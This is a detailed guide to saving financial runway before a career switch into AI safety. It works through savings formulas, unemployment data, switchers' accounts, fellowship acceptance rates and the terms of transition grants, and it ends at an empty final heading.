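# Building financial runway before switching into an AI safety career

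## What financial runway is and how much to save

Financial runway is the number of months a person can live without a salary, given their savings, other income, expenses and the help they can count on from family or friends. Startup founders use "runway" for the time left before a company runs out of money. Career advisers apply it to people who may leave one job before they have the next, and it comes up often in advice on moving into AI safety.

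AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of this work is technical research. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, describes it in *AI safety technical research* as the search for technical ways to prevent dangerous behaviour by AI systems. Much of the other work needs no background in machine learning. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, a May 2026 interview, the nonprofit's co-founder listed operations, communications and government policy among the areas where organisations most need people. Employers include AI companies with safety teams, government institutes that test models, independent evaluation groups, think tanks and universities.

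Many applicants for AI safety jobs are trying to move from another line of work. Successif's *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation*, which draws on more than 400 advising sessions with mid-career and senior professionals, mentions a school principal who got an offer as a research manager at a think tank and a digital designer who became a project director. Moves like these can take months of study, unpaid projects and applications, and hiring is slow, so people may need savings to support themselves in the meantime.

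### From savings to months

The fullest account of the idea is Todd's 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months*. As a formula, the definition there comes to this:

runway in months = (cash + sellable assets) ÷ (monthly expenses − monthly income from other sources)

Someone with $10,000 who spends $1,000 a month has ten months of runway. If they moved back in with their parents and spent $500 a month less, the money would last twenty months. Halving spending extends runway as much as doubling savings, and it is usually quicker. Someone whose family is willing to support them indefinitely has no fixed limit on their runway.

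Runway is money that a career switcher plans to spend after quitting, while an emergency fund is for unplanned events such as a job loss or medical bill. Personal finance experts often recommend keeping three to six months' income in ready cash for emergencies. The two may sit in the same account, but a switcher who spends the whole emergency fund on the career change will have nothing left for an emergency along the way.

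A multiple of salary is also a poor measure of runway. Suppose two people each bring home $5,000 a month and have saved six months' income, $30,000. That would last fifteen months for someone who spends $2,000 a month, but only six for someone who spends their whole income.

### Todd's case for saving

Todd gave two reasons to build runway. One is insurance. Without savings, a brief setback such as falling ill, becoming depressed, looking after a sick relative or losing a job and struggling to find another can do lasting damage to people's confidence and work. The other is that savings let people take risks. Todd knew someone who spent several years writing freelance articles at a loss and made the connections that led to a job in journalism. Another took a year off to read about AI and moved from software engineering into academic AI research. Todd argued that it is hard to find anyone who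 will pay for such periods and that loans do not easily cover them. Grants now pay for some. Any runway left unspent becomes retirement savings, so the insurance costs less than it seems to.

The argument is sensible, but the evidence for its second half comes from a handful of people who succeeded, and nobody counted those who took a year off to read and then went back to their old jobs.

Todd recommends that most people have at least 6 to 12 months of runway, writes that 12 to 18 months "seems reasonable for most people", and adds that up to 24 could be good for flexibility. Runway serves as insurance against lost income and gives people the option to take time off for a career change, and the figures are consistent when each purpose is counted separately. The amount needed for insurance depends on how likely a person is to lose their income, how long similar people take to find work, whether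 anyone depends on them and how much their earnings vary. A young freelancer with a waiting list of clients might need only a couple of months, while someone who could easily be out of work for 6 to 12 months needs more. The option to take six months off for a career change requires another six months of savings.

Todd thought everyone should build the insurance, even if they have to cut their donations to do it. Todd was less sure about the extra months for flexibility, was only "inclined" to think them worthwhile, and advised against cutting donations to zero to save for them. Todd also acknowledged that runway matters less to people who think it especially important to act now.

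In an invented example from the article, Stephanie is a software engineer who would like to found a startup. She takes home $5,000 a month, spends $2,000 and has $8,000 saved, enough for four months at her current spending. If she lost her job, she could save $700 a month by renting out her room and moving in with her partner, and another $300 by spending less on restaurants, the gym and holidays. Her costs would fall to $1,000 a month, and her savings would last eight months.

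Her friends in similar positions have found work within three months, so three months of runway would cover a job loss. To try the startup, she wants another year to test the idea and three more months to find a job if it fails. The total is eighteen months, or $18,000 at her reduced spending. She is $10,000 short, so she decides to save an extra tenth of her income, $500 a month, for twenty months.

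Stephanie's plan depends heavily on her partner. If she kept her room and her spending habits, $18,000 would last nine months instead of the full year. Taking twenty months to save is also a choice. She has $3,000 a month left after living costs, so she could save the $10,000 in under four months if she put aside everything left over.

Stephanie's example is useful because she budgets for failure. A return reserve is the part of the runway that a switcher keeps for finding ordinary work again. Stephanie sets aside three months for this after the startup, and another three in case she loses her current job.

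### The advice and the job market in 2026

According to *Why read this guide?*, 80,000 Hours rewrote its career guide for 2026 partly for people looking to switch mid-career. The guide still covers runway, which its *Career capital* chapter defines as how long someone could comfortably live with no income. The chapter lists runway with skills, connections, credentials and character as five things that put a person in a better position to make a difference later. It doesn't give a target number of months, but recommends asking how much one could save in any job, given its salary and the cost of living that comes with it.

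80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* uses a test instead of the older article's target. The reader writes down a Plan Z, a temporary way to pay the bills if everything else fails, such as living off savings, going back to a previous job, or moving in with family. If that fallback isn't acceptable, the reader should consider spending a while building a safety net before taking the risk. Megan Cansfield, who was aiming for a career in AI policy, had corporate investigations as her Plan Z because she had worked in that field and it tends to do well in recessions. Someone with a fallback like hers can keep a smaller return reserve than someone whose old industry is laying people off.

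The reasoning has survived, and the familiar range of 6 to 12 months goes back to 2015. Like Todd, Clearer Thinking (2017), a website on better decision-making, recommended having at least six months' savings, partly so that people could join a startup or move to a new city without a job waiting.

The 2015 advice needs a newer figure for how long unemployment lasts. Todd cited an average of over seven months in the United States, as of July 2015. In November 2026 the mean was 28.1 weeks, or about six and a half months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A-35. Unemployed total and full-time workers by duration of unemployment* (2026), up from 23.7 weeks a year earlier. The median in November 2026 was 12.6 weeks, well below the mean because a minority of very long spells pulls the mean up. People seeking full-time work are a better comparison for most switchers. Their mean was 30.7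 weeks and their median 15.0, and about a third had been out of work for 27 weeks or more.

These numbers cover people who were still unemployed on the survey date, so they measure unfinished spells and don't forecast how long a job search will take. Long spells are also overrepresented, because someone out of work for a year appears in about twelve monthly counts, while someone out of work for a month appears in only one. Still, the numbers suggest that Stephanie's three months would be on the optimistic side for someone without friends who had just done it.

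### Larger cushions

Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited time or money, think 6 to 12 months is too little. A 2018 proposal called "earning to save" recommends that newcomers give about 1% of their disposable income and save at least 10% of their net income. The target is enough savings to live comfortably for 12 to 36 months, without having to move into their parents' basement. Part of the argument is that people with savings can help others. Friends can lend a spare bedroom to one person in a crisis, but not if everybody in the community has given their savings away. The drawbacks are that charities would receive less in the meantime and the movement's reputation might suffer, since the average American already gives roughly 2%.

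The most demanding figure, three years of runway, comes from a paraphrase of Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, Raemon (2018) recalled asking Critch what he would tell people who wanted to donate to AI safety. Critch said roughly that anyone with that much saved should quit their job, live on the money and study the AI landscape full-time until they know what to do.

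Raemon explained that the three years are meant to allow six months to two years of learning before worry about money sets in, with the third year there to keep that worry away. People who are comfortable with less than a month of savings can get by with less. The plan also suits only people who can direct their own study towards an open-ended goal, in this case understanding the field rather than getting hired in it. Three years is therefore a poor benchmark for a software engineer who already knows which jobs to apply for.

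A commenter replying to *Taking AI risk seriously (thoughts by Critch)* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a field may be growing in a wrong or even harmful way if it grows by having people save up and then study hard in isolation, though they admitted to arguing this more strongly than they believed it. A long runway also makes it easier to over-invest in courses, which Successif has noticed its clients sometimes do because studying feels safer than applying.

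A more flexible rule appeared in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. It recommends having at least six months more runway than you plan to use, and preferably about a year more. The same source advises people without three years' savings to keep their jobs and start on projects in the evenings. The rule's advantage is that it depends on how long the attempt will last, while the others give everyone the same total. It also has a rationale that Todd did not have in 2015: AI may have disrupted the ordinary job market by the time a switcher needs to return to it.

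Successif does not say how many months of runway to save. Its advisers acknowledge that clients worry about money and say they plan around each client's financial constraints. They also suggest freelancing, mainly as a way to build a record of relevant work.

### How long the saving takes

A person who saves a share *s* of their take-home pay lives on the remaining 1 − *s*. Each month of work therefore adds *s*/(1 − *s*) months of runway, provided that they keep spending at the same rate after they leave their job. Saving a larger share extends the runway both by increasing their savings and by lowering the monthly spending those savings have to cover.

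| Share of take-home pay saved | Runway from one month of work | Months of work for 12 months of runway |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 months | 108 |
| 20% | 0.25 months | 48 |
| 30% | 0.43 months | 28 |
| 40% | 0.67 months | 18 |
| 50% | 1 month | 12 |

The top row shows that earning to save is slow at its minimum rate of 10%. Reaching the bottom of its target range takes nine years, and reaching the top takes twenty-seven. Saving 10% can work as a habit for someone with no plans to move, but a person who wants to switch soon has to save several times as much. A well-paid job and modest living costs help a lot with that.

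Spending often changes on the day the salary stops. Consider an invented switcher in the United States who takes home $9,000 a month and spends $4,500. After quitting, this person has to pay $700 a month for health insurance that the employer used to cover, so costs rise to $5,200. The plan is to try for nine months and keep a four-month return reserve:

- nine months of trying: 9 × $5,200 = $46,800
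- four months of return reserve: 4 × $5,200 = $20,800
- total: $67,600

Saving $4,500 a month, the switcher needs fifteen months to reach the total, two more than the formula alone would have given, because of the insurance. If the switcher can earn $1,500 a month after tax from freelance work during the nine months, the total falls by $13,500 to $54,100, which takes twelve months to save. Freelancing takes time away from the search, but work close enough to AI safety to show to employers can also help with it.

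The same budget puts a price on each recommendation:

| Recommendation | Months | Cost at $5,200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer Thinking | at least 6 | $31,200 |
| Todd, minimum for most people | 6–12 | $31,200–$62,400 |
| Todd, reasonable for most people | 12–18 | $62,400–$93,600 |
| Todd, upper end for flexibility | 24 | $124,800 |
| Nine-month attempt plus a cushion of 6–12 months | 15–21 | $78,000–$109,200 |
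| Earning to save | 12–36 | $62,400–$187,200 |
| Critch, as Raemon reported | 36 | $187,200 |

The least certain number in the invented budget is the four months for getting back into ordinary work. If the search took seven months, the switcher would need another $15,600. The reserve can cover the search only if the switcher doesn't spend it beforehand, so they would have to start looking for ordinary work once the account is down to $20,800, even if an application in AI safety is still open.

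## How long the switch takes and what switchers report

A single slow application could take up most of the nine months that the invented switcher set aside for trying to switch. One senior professional who applied to manage a small AI safety team went through eight stages over eight months, including a work trial, several interviews with the organisation's leaders and eight hours of sample tasks, known as work tests.

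This account comes from an interview study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. It followed the interviewers' earlier article about generalists, which in this field means people whose skills lie outside research and policy, such as operations or communications. They did 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced professionals seriously trying to get into AI safety and 7 with organisation leaders and people working on recruitment and training. The professionals had 15 years' experience on average, and 13 people described the move as their most complicated career change.

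One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reviewers may spend from 30 seconds to about five minutes on each candidate. Many applications are weak, and some candidates use AI to write a CV that fits the job perfectly and then can't discuss it on a call. Even so, one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance.

At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting their families. Three had received paid fellowships or grants to cover the transition. Seven had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable. The reasons people gave up included money and not knowing whether they had any chance of getting in.

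Seven out of 18 is 39%, but this shouldn't be read as a dropout rate because most of the professionals came to the study through the first article, and people who had struggled to enter the field had more reason to respond to it than people who had found a job easily. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those who were still trying. The study is good evidence that experienced people can spend many months trying to switch without getting paid work, but it doesn't reliably measure how often this happens.

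### Estimates from three months to two years

Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, is much more optimistic. He thinks people from many backgrounds can switch within three months if they are efficient and driven. He recommends steps such as reading the basics, trying small projects, meeting people in the field and applying early.

Beard has spoken with hundreds of people who want to work on AI risk, and almost everyone he advised who found a job had followed these steps. That is a reason to follow them, but it is weak evidence of how long they take. People who never found a job may have followed them too, and Beard doesn't report how many of his advisees switched or how many months they needed. He also doesn't say whether the three months end with a job offer, a fellowship or a first serious project. He warns that people without much relevant experience may first need a year of building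 skills in a job outside AI safety, which would put their total well over three months.

Even a strong candidate has little time. According to *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, the Pivotal fellowship, a paid research programme, starts two or three months after people apply, so one application could take up Beard's whole period.

*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who expected to need years but got an operations role in AI policy within three months, with help from community connections, volunteer experience and some financial flexibility. When that role ended, the engineer took a break and started looking for a new project. A switcher whose first job is temporary may soon need savings again.

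Other estimates are longer. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of learning and job hunting and to make sure they can afford it. A Successif staff member wrote that the people it helps typically take 6 to 18 months, and mentioned one who had needed two years. Successif works with mid-career and senior clients, so its range is probably the best guide for someone leaving a well-paid job, though it too covers only people who completed the switch. Saving enough for only three months would be risky, although a switch that fast is possible.

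### Switchers who kept some income

A long switch doesn't have to mean a long time without pay. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, an urban planning consultant describes starting to look for work on existential risk in late 2023, when he was 57. By the end of 2024 he had spent about 740 hours on courses, conferences, applications and related contract work, and had spoken one-to-one with about 140 people. He was still looking in March 2025. He later reported that he became operations director of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, on 3 June 2025.

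That took around eighteen months and about 50 rejections. He had kept his old job with a reduced workload, and his family supported him, so he had no strict deadline. In the first four months of 2025, employers paid him $1,510 for 27 hours of work tests. The hourly rate was decent, but the total would have covered less than nine days of the hypothetical switcher's spending.

He thought his core skills had barely changed during the search. He had learned how the field worked and met people who could vouch for him, and three of the references he gave MATS came from contract work and a startup programme he did during that time. Experienced people may spend much of the search becoming known to employers. Savings or a part-time job can pay for that time.

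The school principal whom Successif mentions took an indirect route into AI safety. He left his school in Abu Dhabi in 2022 and worked in evaluation and consulting first. The first step he lists is a talk in April 2024. He logged more than 170 actions, about 40% of them job applications and work tests, and received the think tank's offer in June 2025. He turned it down because of the work-life balance and accepted a job at Successif in July. He had earlier passed up a chance to co-found a charity, partly because he needed stable employment sooner.

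In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes her attempt to move into AI safety. She became worried about AI in late 2025 and started volunteering for two organisations. She led the redesign of an events page for one and rebuilt the other's website. Career advisers and people she met at a conference told her the field needed her skills, but by June 2026 she had some promising leads and no contracts.

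Marais kept taking commercial projects, so she wasn't living on savings alone. But she spent six months treating her paid work "like a side project". For a freelancer, the cost of switching includes lost income from clients they didn't have time for, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't come out of savings.

One of the slower switchers, a product manager in finance, took several years to make the move while working full-time and raising a family, before starting as a research manager at MATS in January 2025.

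### Switchers who stopped or were still looking

A web developer who quit in 2017 spent about a year studying machine learning, having checked the plan with several people, including an 80,000 Hours adviser. The developer then applied to OpenAI, Ought (a research organisation) and perhaps a couple of others, but none made an offer. Burnt out and demotivated, the developer went back to web development and later counted the attempt as a failure.

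The developer now advises people in the same position to apply for funding as soon as possible and to set a hard deadline for returning to the job market, preferably within four to six months, unless they have made progress that excites someone else. There were far fewer employers to apply to in 2017, so this case is weak evidence of the odds today. But it shows that someone can return to their old line of work after a failed year, and that they may be in poor shape to start looking by then.

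*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) is a former software developer's account of a failed switch in Canada. The developer decided in early 2023 to move into AI policy, took a master's degree with the help of scholarships, and then did a government placement. The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations connected with a major international report on AI safety. A year after the placement ended, the developer had not had a single interview and stopped trying.

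People in the field repeatedly told the developer that they sounded extremely well qualified. The developer later blamed a shortage of jobs in Canada, a lack of direct policy experience and the assumption that an obvious need would mean vacancies. The scholarships had eased the cost of retraining, and the developer ran out of energy rather than money. A longer runway would have allowed more applications, but nothing in the story suggests that those applications would have gone better.

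*Not knowing how this ends* is a post by a woman who left a 20-year aviation career in September 2025 without another job lined up. She was too worn out to imagine what she would do next until she had left and had time to recover. She has since applied for jobs and programmes in AI safety and several other areas, and was still looking in 2026. She jokes at the end of the post that a "declining fuel situation" might force an ending.

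In another post, on LessWrong, a recent graduate describes trying full-time to enter the field, starting in March 2025. After about seven months of mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, the writer found this discouraging and started offering help directly to existing projects. The writer mentions no paid job and had support from the EA Hotel, which offers free or cheap room and board to people working to improve the world. Someone with few commitments can live like that for a while, but it would be much harder with a mortgage or children.

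A commenter on the same post had worked full-time on reducing AI risk for five years without a salary and had used up most of their savings. They were content with this. People who need an income, though, may do the work for years before they are paid for it.

### Competition for places

MATS pairs about 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and 126 received offers. Pivotal only estimates its acceptance rate. The job figures below come from the interview study and from rejection emails the urban planner received.

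| Opening | Applicants | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special projects post | 670 | 1 | 0.15% |
| Operations manager | about 370 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Operations lead | about 170 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Chief of staff | about 130 | 1 | 0.8% |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Pivotal | not given | 38 in 2025 | about 3.5% |

The jobs look far harder to get than the fellowships, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because each job has only one place and many of its applicants may not fit it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) says many generalist openings seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. This would explain why organisations complain of a shortage while people like Marais can't find paid work. A reported shortage of generalists is therefore weak evidence that any particular generalist will be hired.

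Fellowships have become much more competitive since 2022. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Among applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%. A comment from Pivotal suggests that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes have since held roughly steady, because the number of places has grown with the number of applicants. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

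More fellowship places also mean more people looking for jobs afterwards. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, even though many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Generalists have fewer programmes to apply to.

Pivotal points out that a person's chance of acceptance can differ from the average rate, to encourage people who might otherwise not apply. One reader replied that the chances are probably very uneven, with a few applicants likely to get in and most having almost no hope. If so, sending more applications helps less than it seems to. Ten independent applications with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance of at least one acceptance, but the same gap in a CV can cause all ten to fail.

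Selection is also partly luck. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort. These figures cover only people who got in, but they suggest that a rejection is weak evidence of how well someone would have done. Reapplying can be sensible, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. But reapplying means waiting for another round, and each application takes work. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on one unsuccessful MATS application.

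### Why stories cannot give a success rate

People who succeed have more reason to write about it, because they have a finished story, advice to give and often a new employer who would like the story told. The former aviation worker noticed that many of the accounts she had read came from people who had already succeeded. The school principal listed survivorship bias among the weaknesses of his own account.

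Suppose that a share *p* of switchers succeed, that a share *a* of those who succeed publish their story, and that a share *b* of the others do. Then:

share of published stories that are successes = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In a hypothetical group of 100 people trying to switch, 20 succeed. Half of those 20 write about their experience, as do 5% of the other 80. That produces ten stories of success and four of failure or continued searching, so a reader would see success in 71% of the stories when the true rate was 20%. Nobody can calculate the true rate from the stories without knowing what share of each group writes one.

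Published timings have a similar problem. Averages of completed switches make the process look quicker than it is because they leave out people who are still looking. The urban planner's eighteen months counted as a successful switch only once he got the job, and someone who started on the same day and is still looking would not be included.

The interview study may be biased in the opposite direction because of how its participants were found, but combining it with success stories wouldn't cancel out the two biases. Nobody knows how large either bias is.

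Figures from training programmes cover only the people they admitted. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS report that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If that also held for the summer 2026 cohort, 57 of every 1,000 applicants would get offers and about 46 would go on to work in the field. The figure excludes the other 943, who might find another way in or give up. MATS also warns that its alumni survey is voluntary and that those who answer tend to be more successful.

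Measuring the success rate would require listing people who started trying to switch at about the same time, then checking on every one of them a year or two later. Career advisers are well placed to do this, since they meet people near the start.

### Who can afford to wait

Karen Maria Alston, who has followed a similar path, asked in a reply to Marais whether the process selects people who can afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. She argued that volunteering, writing in public and constant study may be reasonable signs of commitment, but that they are hardest for experienced professionals with financial obligations. One of her career mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn an income.

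Three people in the interview study said they could afford the transition but knew others who could not. A LessWrong commenter said they had seen people pressured into quitting jobs or degrees to prove their commitment, even when quitting would have put their families in financial trouble.

Marais agreed that this selection happens, but wondered whether some of it was appropriate in a field that depends on a fairly small pool of donors. She has a point about the jobs themselves, because an organisation may lose its main grant, and someone who would find that unbearable might be happier elsewhere.

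Waiting without pay is a poor test of this, though, because it mostly measures savings, rent and whether a partner has a salary. A parent with a mortgage might happily accept a one-year contract with no promise of renewal but be unable to go a year without income. A 23-year-old living with their parents could manage the unpaid year and then leave for a better-paid job.

Employers can test people in other ways. Beard notes that many AI safety organisations use paid work tests and grade them anonymously, which lets outsiders show what they can do without volunteering first. Marais and another commenter, Mark Aiken, favoured short paid contracts, such as hiring someone to write a communications strategy or tidy up a recruitment process. The organisation would get useful work and see how the applicant did it, and the applicant could pay the rent in the meantime.

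## Grants and paid places that can replace savings

A short paid contract covers the rent for a few weeks, while a transition grant can cover a whole attempt to switch careers. The grant pays someone to study, explore or look for work full-time before they have a job in the field. If no job follows, the loss falls on the funder rather than on the switcher's savings.

People can also spread the risk among themselves. In the 80,000 Hours article on runway, Todd imagined four people who each have a 1/4 chance of losing their job in the next year and would need $20,000 if they did. They can each put $5,000 into a common pot instead of saving $20,000 alone, because on average only one of them will need the money.

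The actual number will often differ from the average. If the four job losses are independent, the chances are:

- nobody needs the money: (3/4)⁴ = 32%
- exactly one person needs it: 4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³ = 42%
- two or more need it: 100% − 32% − 42% = 26%

The pot falls short about a quarter of the time, and people who were counting on $20,000 get $10,000 or less. If everyone pays in $10,000, the pot can support two people and falls short only 5% of the time, but each member has to contribute twice as much. If all four work in the same industry, one round of layoffs could also leave them all needing money at once.

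Todd himself worried about freeloading, because somebody has to decide who deserves a payout. Freeloading is a bigger problem for career changes than for layoffs, since people choose when to quit. If the promise of a payout raised each member's chance of claiming to 1/2, the $5,000 pot would fall short 69% of the time.

A grant avoids the shortfall because the money comes from outside the group. A funder with dozens of grantees can also accept failures that would be very costly for one person. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, expects most of its early-stage AI grants to achieve little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for them. To deal with freeloading, funders select applicants carefully and check on them afterwards.

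For the hypothetical switcher who spends $5,200 a month after quitting, a nine-month attempt costs $46,800. A grant of that size would cover all of those expenses, so a failed attempt would cost the switcher less. They would still give up the $4,500 a month they were saving in their old job, or $40,500 over the nine months.

### The two main programmes

The newer programme is *Career Transition Grants*, run by BlueDot Impact, a UK organisation that runs courses on AI safety. It gives people $20,000 to $200,000 to spend a fixed period moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. In March 2026 the programme was still being developed under the name *The Bridge*. By November BlueDot had awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants. The mean grant, about $63,000, would cover twelve months of the hypothetical switcher's spending before tax. A typical grant may be smaller, since a few awards near the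 maximum would raise the mean. BlueDot doesn't give the number of applicants, so these figures can't be used to estimate an applicant's chances.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder known until recently as Open Philanthropy, launched its programme in 2020 to pay for graduate study and later opened it explicitly to people further into their careers and to periods of exploration. It recommended about $6.7 million in these grants from 2022 to 2024. BlueDot has come close to that three-year total in its first year, so someone switching in 2026 has more grant money to apply for than most of the people whose stories are online had.

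Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* gives examples of people it would consider. One is an experienced management consultant who wants three months to explore ways of using their skills and to apply for jobs. Another is a former senior machine learning engineer who wants six months of independent study. The programmes differ in several ways that matter to someone planning a budget:

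| | BlueDot | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $20,000–$200,000 | applicant proposes a budget |
| Time to a decision | about two weeks | aims for six weeks |
| Master's degrees and PhDs | rarely | yes |
| Part-time transitions | no | has funded at least one |
| Countries | excludes 23, including India and China | open to all |
| If the grantee finds other income | takes back unspent money if they get a full-time job | may change the amount or length |

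BlueDot's full-time rule would exclude the urban planner, who kept his old job with a reduced workload while he looked for a new one. Coefficient Giving is more flexible. It gave Robi Rahman, a former chemical engineer, a grant for four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree.

BlueDot also wants evidence that applicants have already started, such as research, writing or organising, or strong work of a similar kind in another field. Grantees send brief weekly updates, have regular check-ins and write a final report. These requirements are a reasonable answer to Todd's question about freeloading, and some people will find the structure helpful. Others will miss the freedom that savings give them to read for three months without reporting to anyone. BlueDot expects plans to change, though, and accepts applicants who don't yet know exactly how they want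 to contribute.

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot for the next several weeks but still make the final decisions itself. The notice was still up in July. Anyone applying to both may want to ask whether they still evaluate applications together, because a second application adds less if the same people read both.

### Applicants who could pay for themselves

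Someone leaving a well-paid job may be able to fund their own switch, and Coefficient Giving and BlueDot treat this differently. Coefficient Giving looks for people who are "otherwise unable to find sufficient funding", or whose other funding comes with significant restrictions. It may turn down promising applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere. BlueDot asks what the money would change, such as when the person could start, whether they could work full-time or how ambitious they could be. It doesn't require the move to be impossible without its help.

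The hypothetical switcher has a good answer to BlueDot's question. If a grant paid for the attempt, they would need to save only the return reserve and could start about ten months earlier. The question would be harder for someone who already has three years' expenses saved, and it probably should be, because a grant would mostly replace money they could have spent themselves.

A strict test of need can discourage saving, because it favors an applicant who has saved nothing over an equally promising one who earned the same salary and saved. Coefficient Giving may not intend this. Its criteria mention funding and support from other sources but don't explain how it treats an applicant's own savings. A person with a lot of savings should ask whether they qualify before assuming they don't, and shouldn't spend the money just to look needier.

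### Smaller grants and cheap lodging

People who need less than $20,000 can apply for BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, which can pay for time, living costs and research expenses. BlueDot takes about five days on average to decide, and is more likely to fund people who have taken its courses or are active in the field.

The average Rapid Grant is much smaller than the maximum. BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million across 1,359 Rapid Grants by November 2026, a mean of about $3,200, which wouldn't cover one month for the hypothetical switcher. The mean is low partly because the programme started with tiny grants. According to BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, an early batch of 77 averaged roughly $650 each, and most paid for computing costs. A larger request for living costs may have a better chance now, but a Rapid Grant is most useful for a small project that someone can do before leaving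 their job.

Older advice often recommends the Long-Term Future Fund to career switchers. The fund made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million from 2017 onwards, but in August 2026 its managers announced that they were stepping back and closing it. *Closing the LTFF* explains that some grants, including those to individuals, could be legally complex for the charity hosting the fund, and that other funders had since set up programmes for career transitions.

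EA Funds has replaced it with the *Transformative AI Fund*, which concentrates on new projects and typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Individuals can apply, and the fund's scope includes training for researchers and practitioners. But EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people and too few ways to start organisations, so someone with a project to launch looks like a better fit than someone who wants six months to study and apply for jobs.

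Free lodging extends runway by cutting expenses, mainly for people who can give up their own home while they stay. The EA Hotel, also called CEEALAR, lets guests pay what they can. In *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel*, CEEALAR offered meals, accommodation and a place to work, and was willing to cover the full cost for people who needed it. It doesn't require particular qualifications, and in early 2025 it tried to answer applications within 7 to 14 days.

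### Paid fellowships

A paid fellowship replaces savings for a few months and provides mentors, colleagues and something to show employers. The fellowships in the table are for researchers, although MATS also has a track for founders and generalists. The last column is the number of months the stipend, before tax, would cover at $5,200 a month, minus the length of the programme.

| Fellowship | Length | Stipend | Total | Extra runway afterwards |
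|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | $19,200 | 0.9 months |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | $42,000 | 3.1 months |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $66,700 | 8.8 months |

MATS pays less but covers housing, meals and travel, so a fellow who sublets their flat could save much more than the table shows. It also offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of fellows who apply for one get it. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* is in person at a research centre in Berkeley, California, and doesn't list housing among its benefits, so local rent could use up much of the surplus.

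The AI company Anthropic quoted its weekly stipend for fellows in the cohorts that started in May and July 2026. Applicants must program fluently in Python and have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because the company doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. It doesn't promise fellows a job, but it reported in November 2026 that over 35% of those from past cohorts had later joined full-time.

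Generalists have fewer options. The Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley, pays $6,000 a month and covers housing and travel. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes its small summer 2026 cohort. Two of the residents were setting up Lateral Workshop, a free three-day programme for experienced professionals considering AI safety. The workshop can't replace a salary, but it is short enough to attend without leaving a job.

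MATS has also launched a Residency for experienced researchers, which supports work on an ambitious research agenda for 6 to 24 months. MATS says it has room for up to 30 people a year, and its incubation track requires evidence of research ability. That makes it more useful to someone already in the field than to someone trying to get in.

Living expenses during the wait before a fellowship can exceed the stipend. Applications for the winter 2027 MATS cohort closed on 6 September 2026, MATS planned to send offers by mid-November, and the programme starts on 19 January. A person who quit on the deadline would go about four and a half months without pay. At $5,200 a month, they would spend about $23,000, which is more than the $19,200 stipend. Most applicants don't get in, so it makes sense to apply while employed and resign only after an offer.

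### Two funded switches

Bryce Cai had co-founded a startup that made computational biology tools easier to use. After health problems in 2023, he reconsidered his career, and Coefficient Giving gave him a grant to spend three to six months moving into technical AI safety research. The grant paid his living expenses and came with an invitation to spend a week at Constellation.

Cai planned to work through introductory projects on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Then SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. With Coefficient Giving's support, he dropped his original plan and built a test of how well AI agents can use biology software to design proteins. SecureBio later hired him full-time.

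Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft when she took a BlueDot course and decided to switch to AI safety. A grant let her quit, study over the summer and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at the University of California, Berkeley, before joining what is now the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. BlueDot's current programme would probably turn down the same request because it rarely pays for degrees.

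Coefficient Giving chose both stories for its own website, along with two other successful ones, and doesn't say there how many grantees failed to find work in the field. The stories are useful for understanding how people spend grants, but not for estimating how often grants succeed.

Cai thinks his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. This modest estimate is believable because he had co-founded a company and would have had other ways to support himself. Someone without savings might not attempt the move at all without the same grant.

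### Why grantees still need savings

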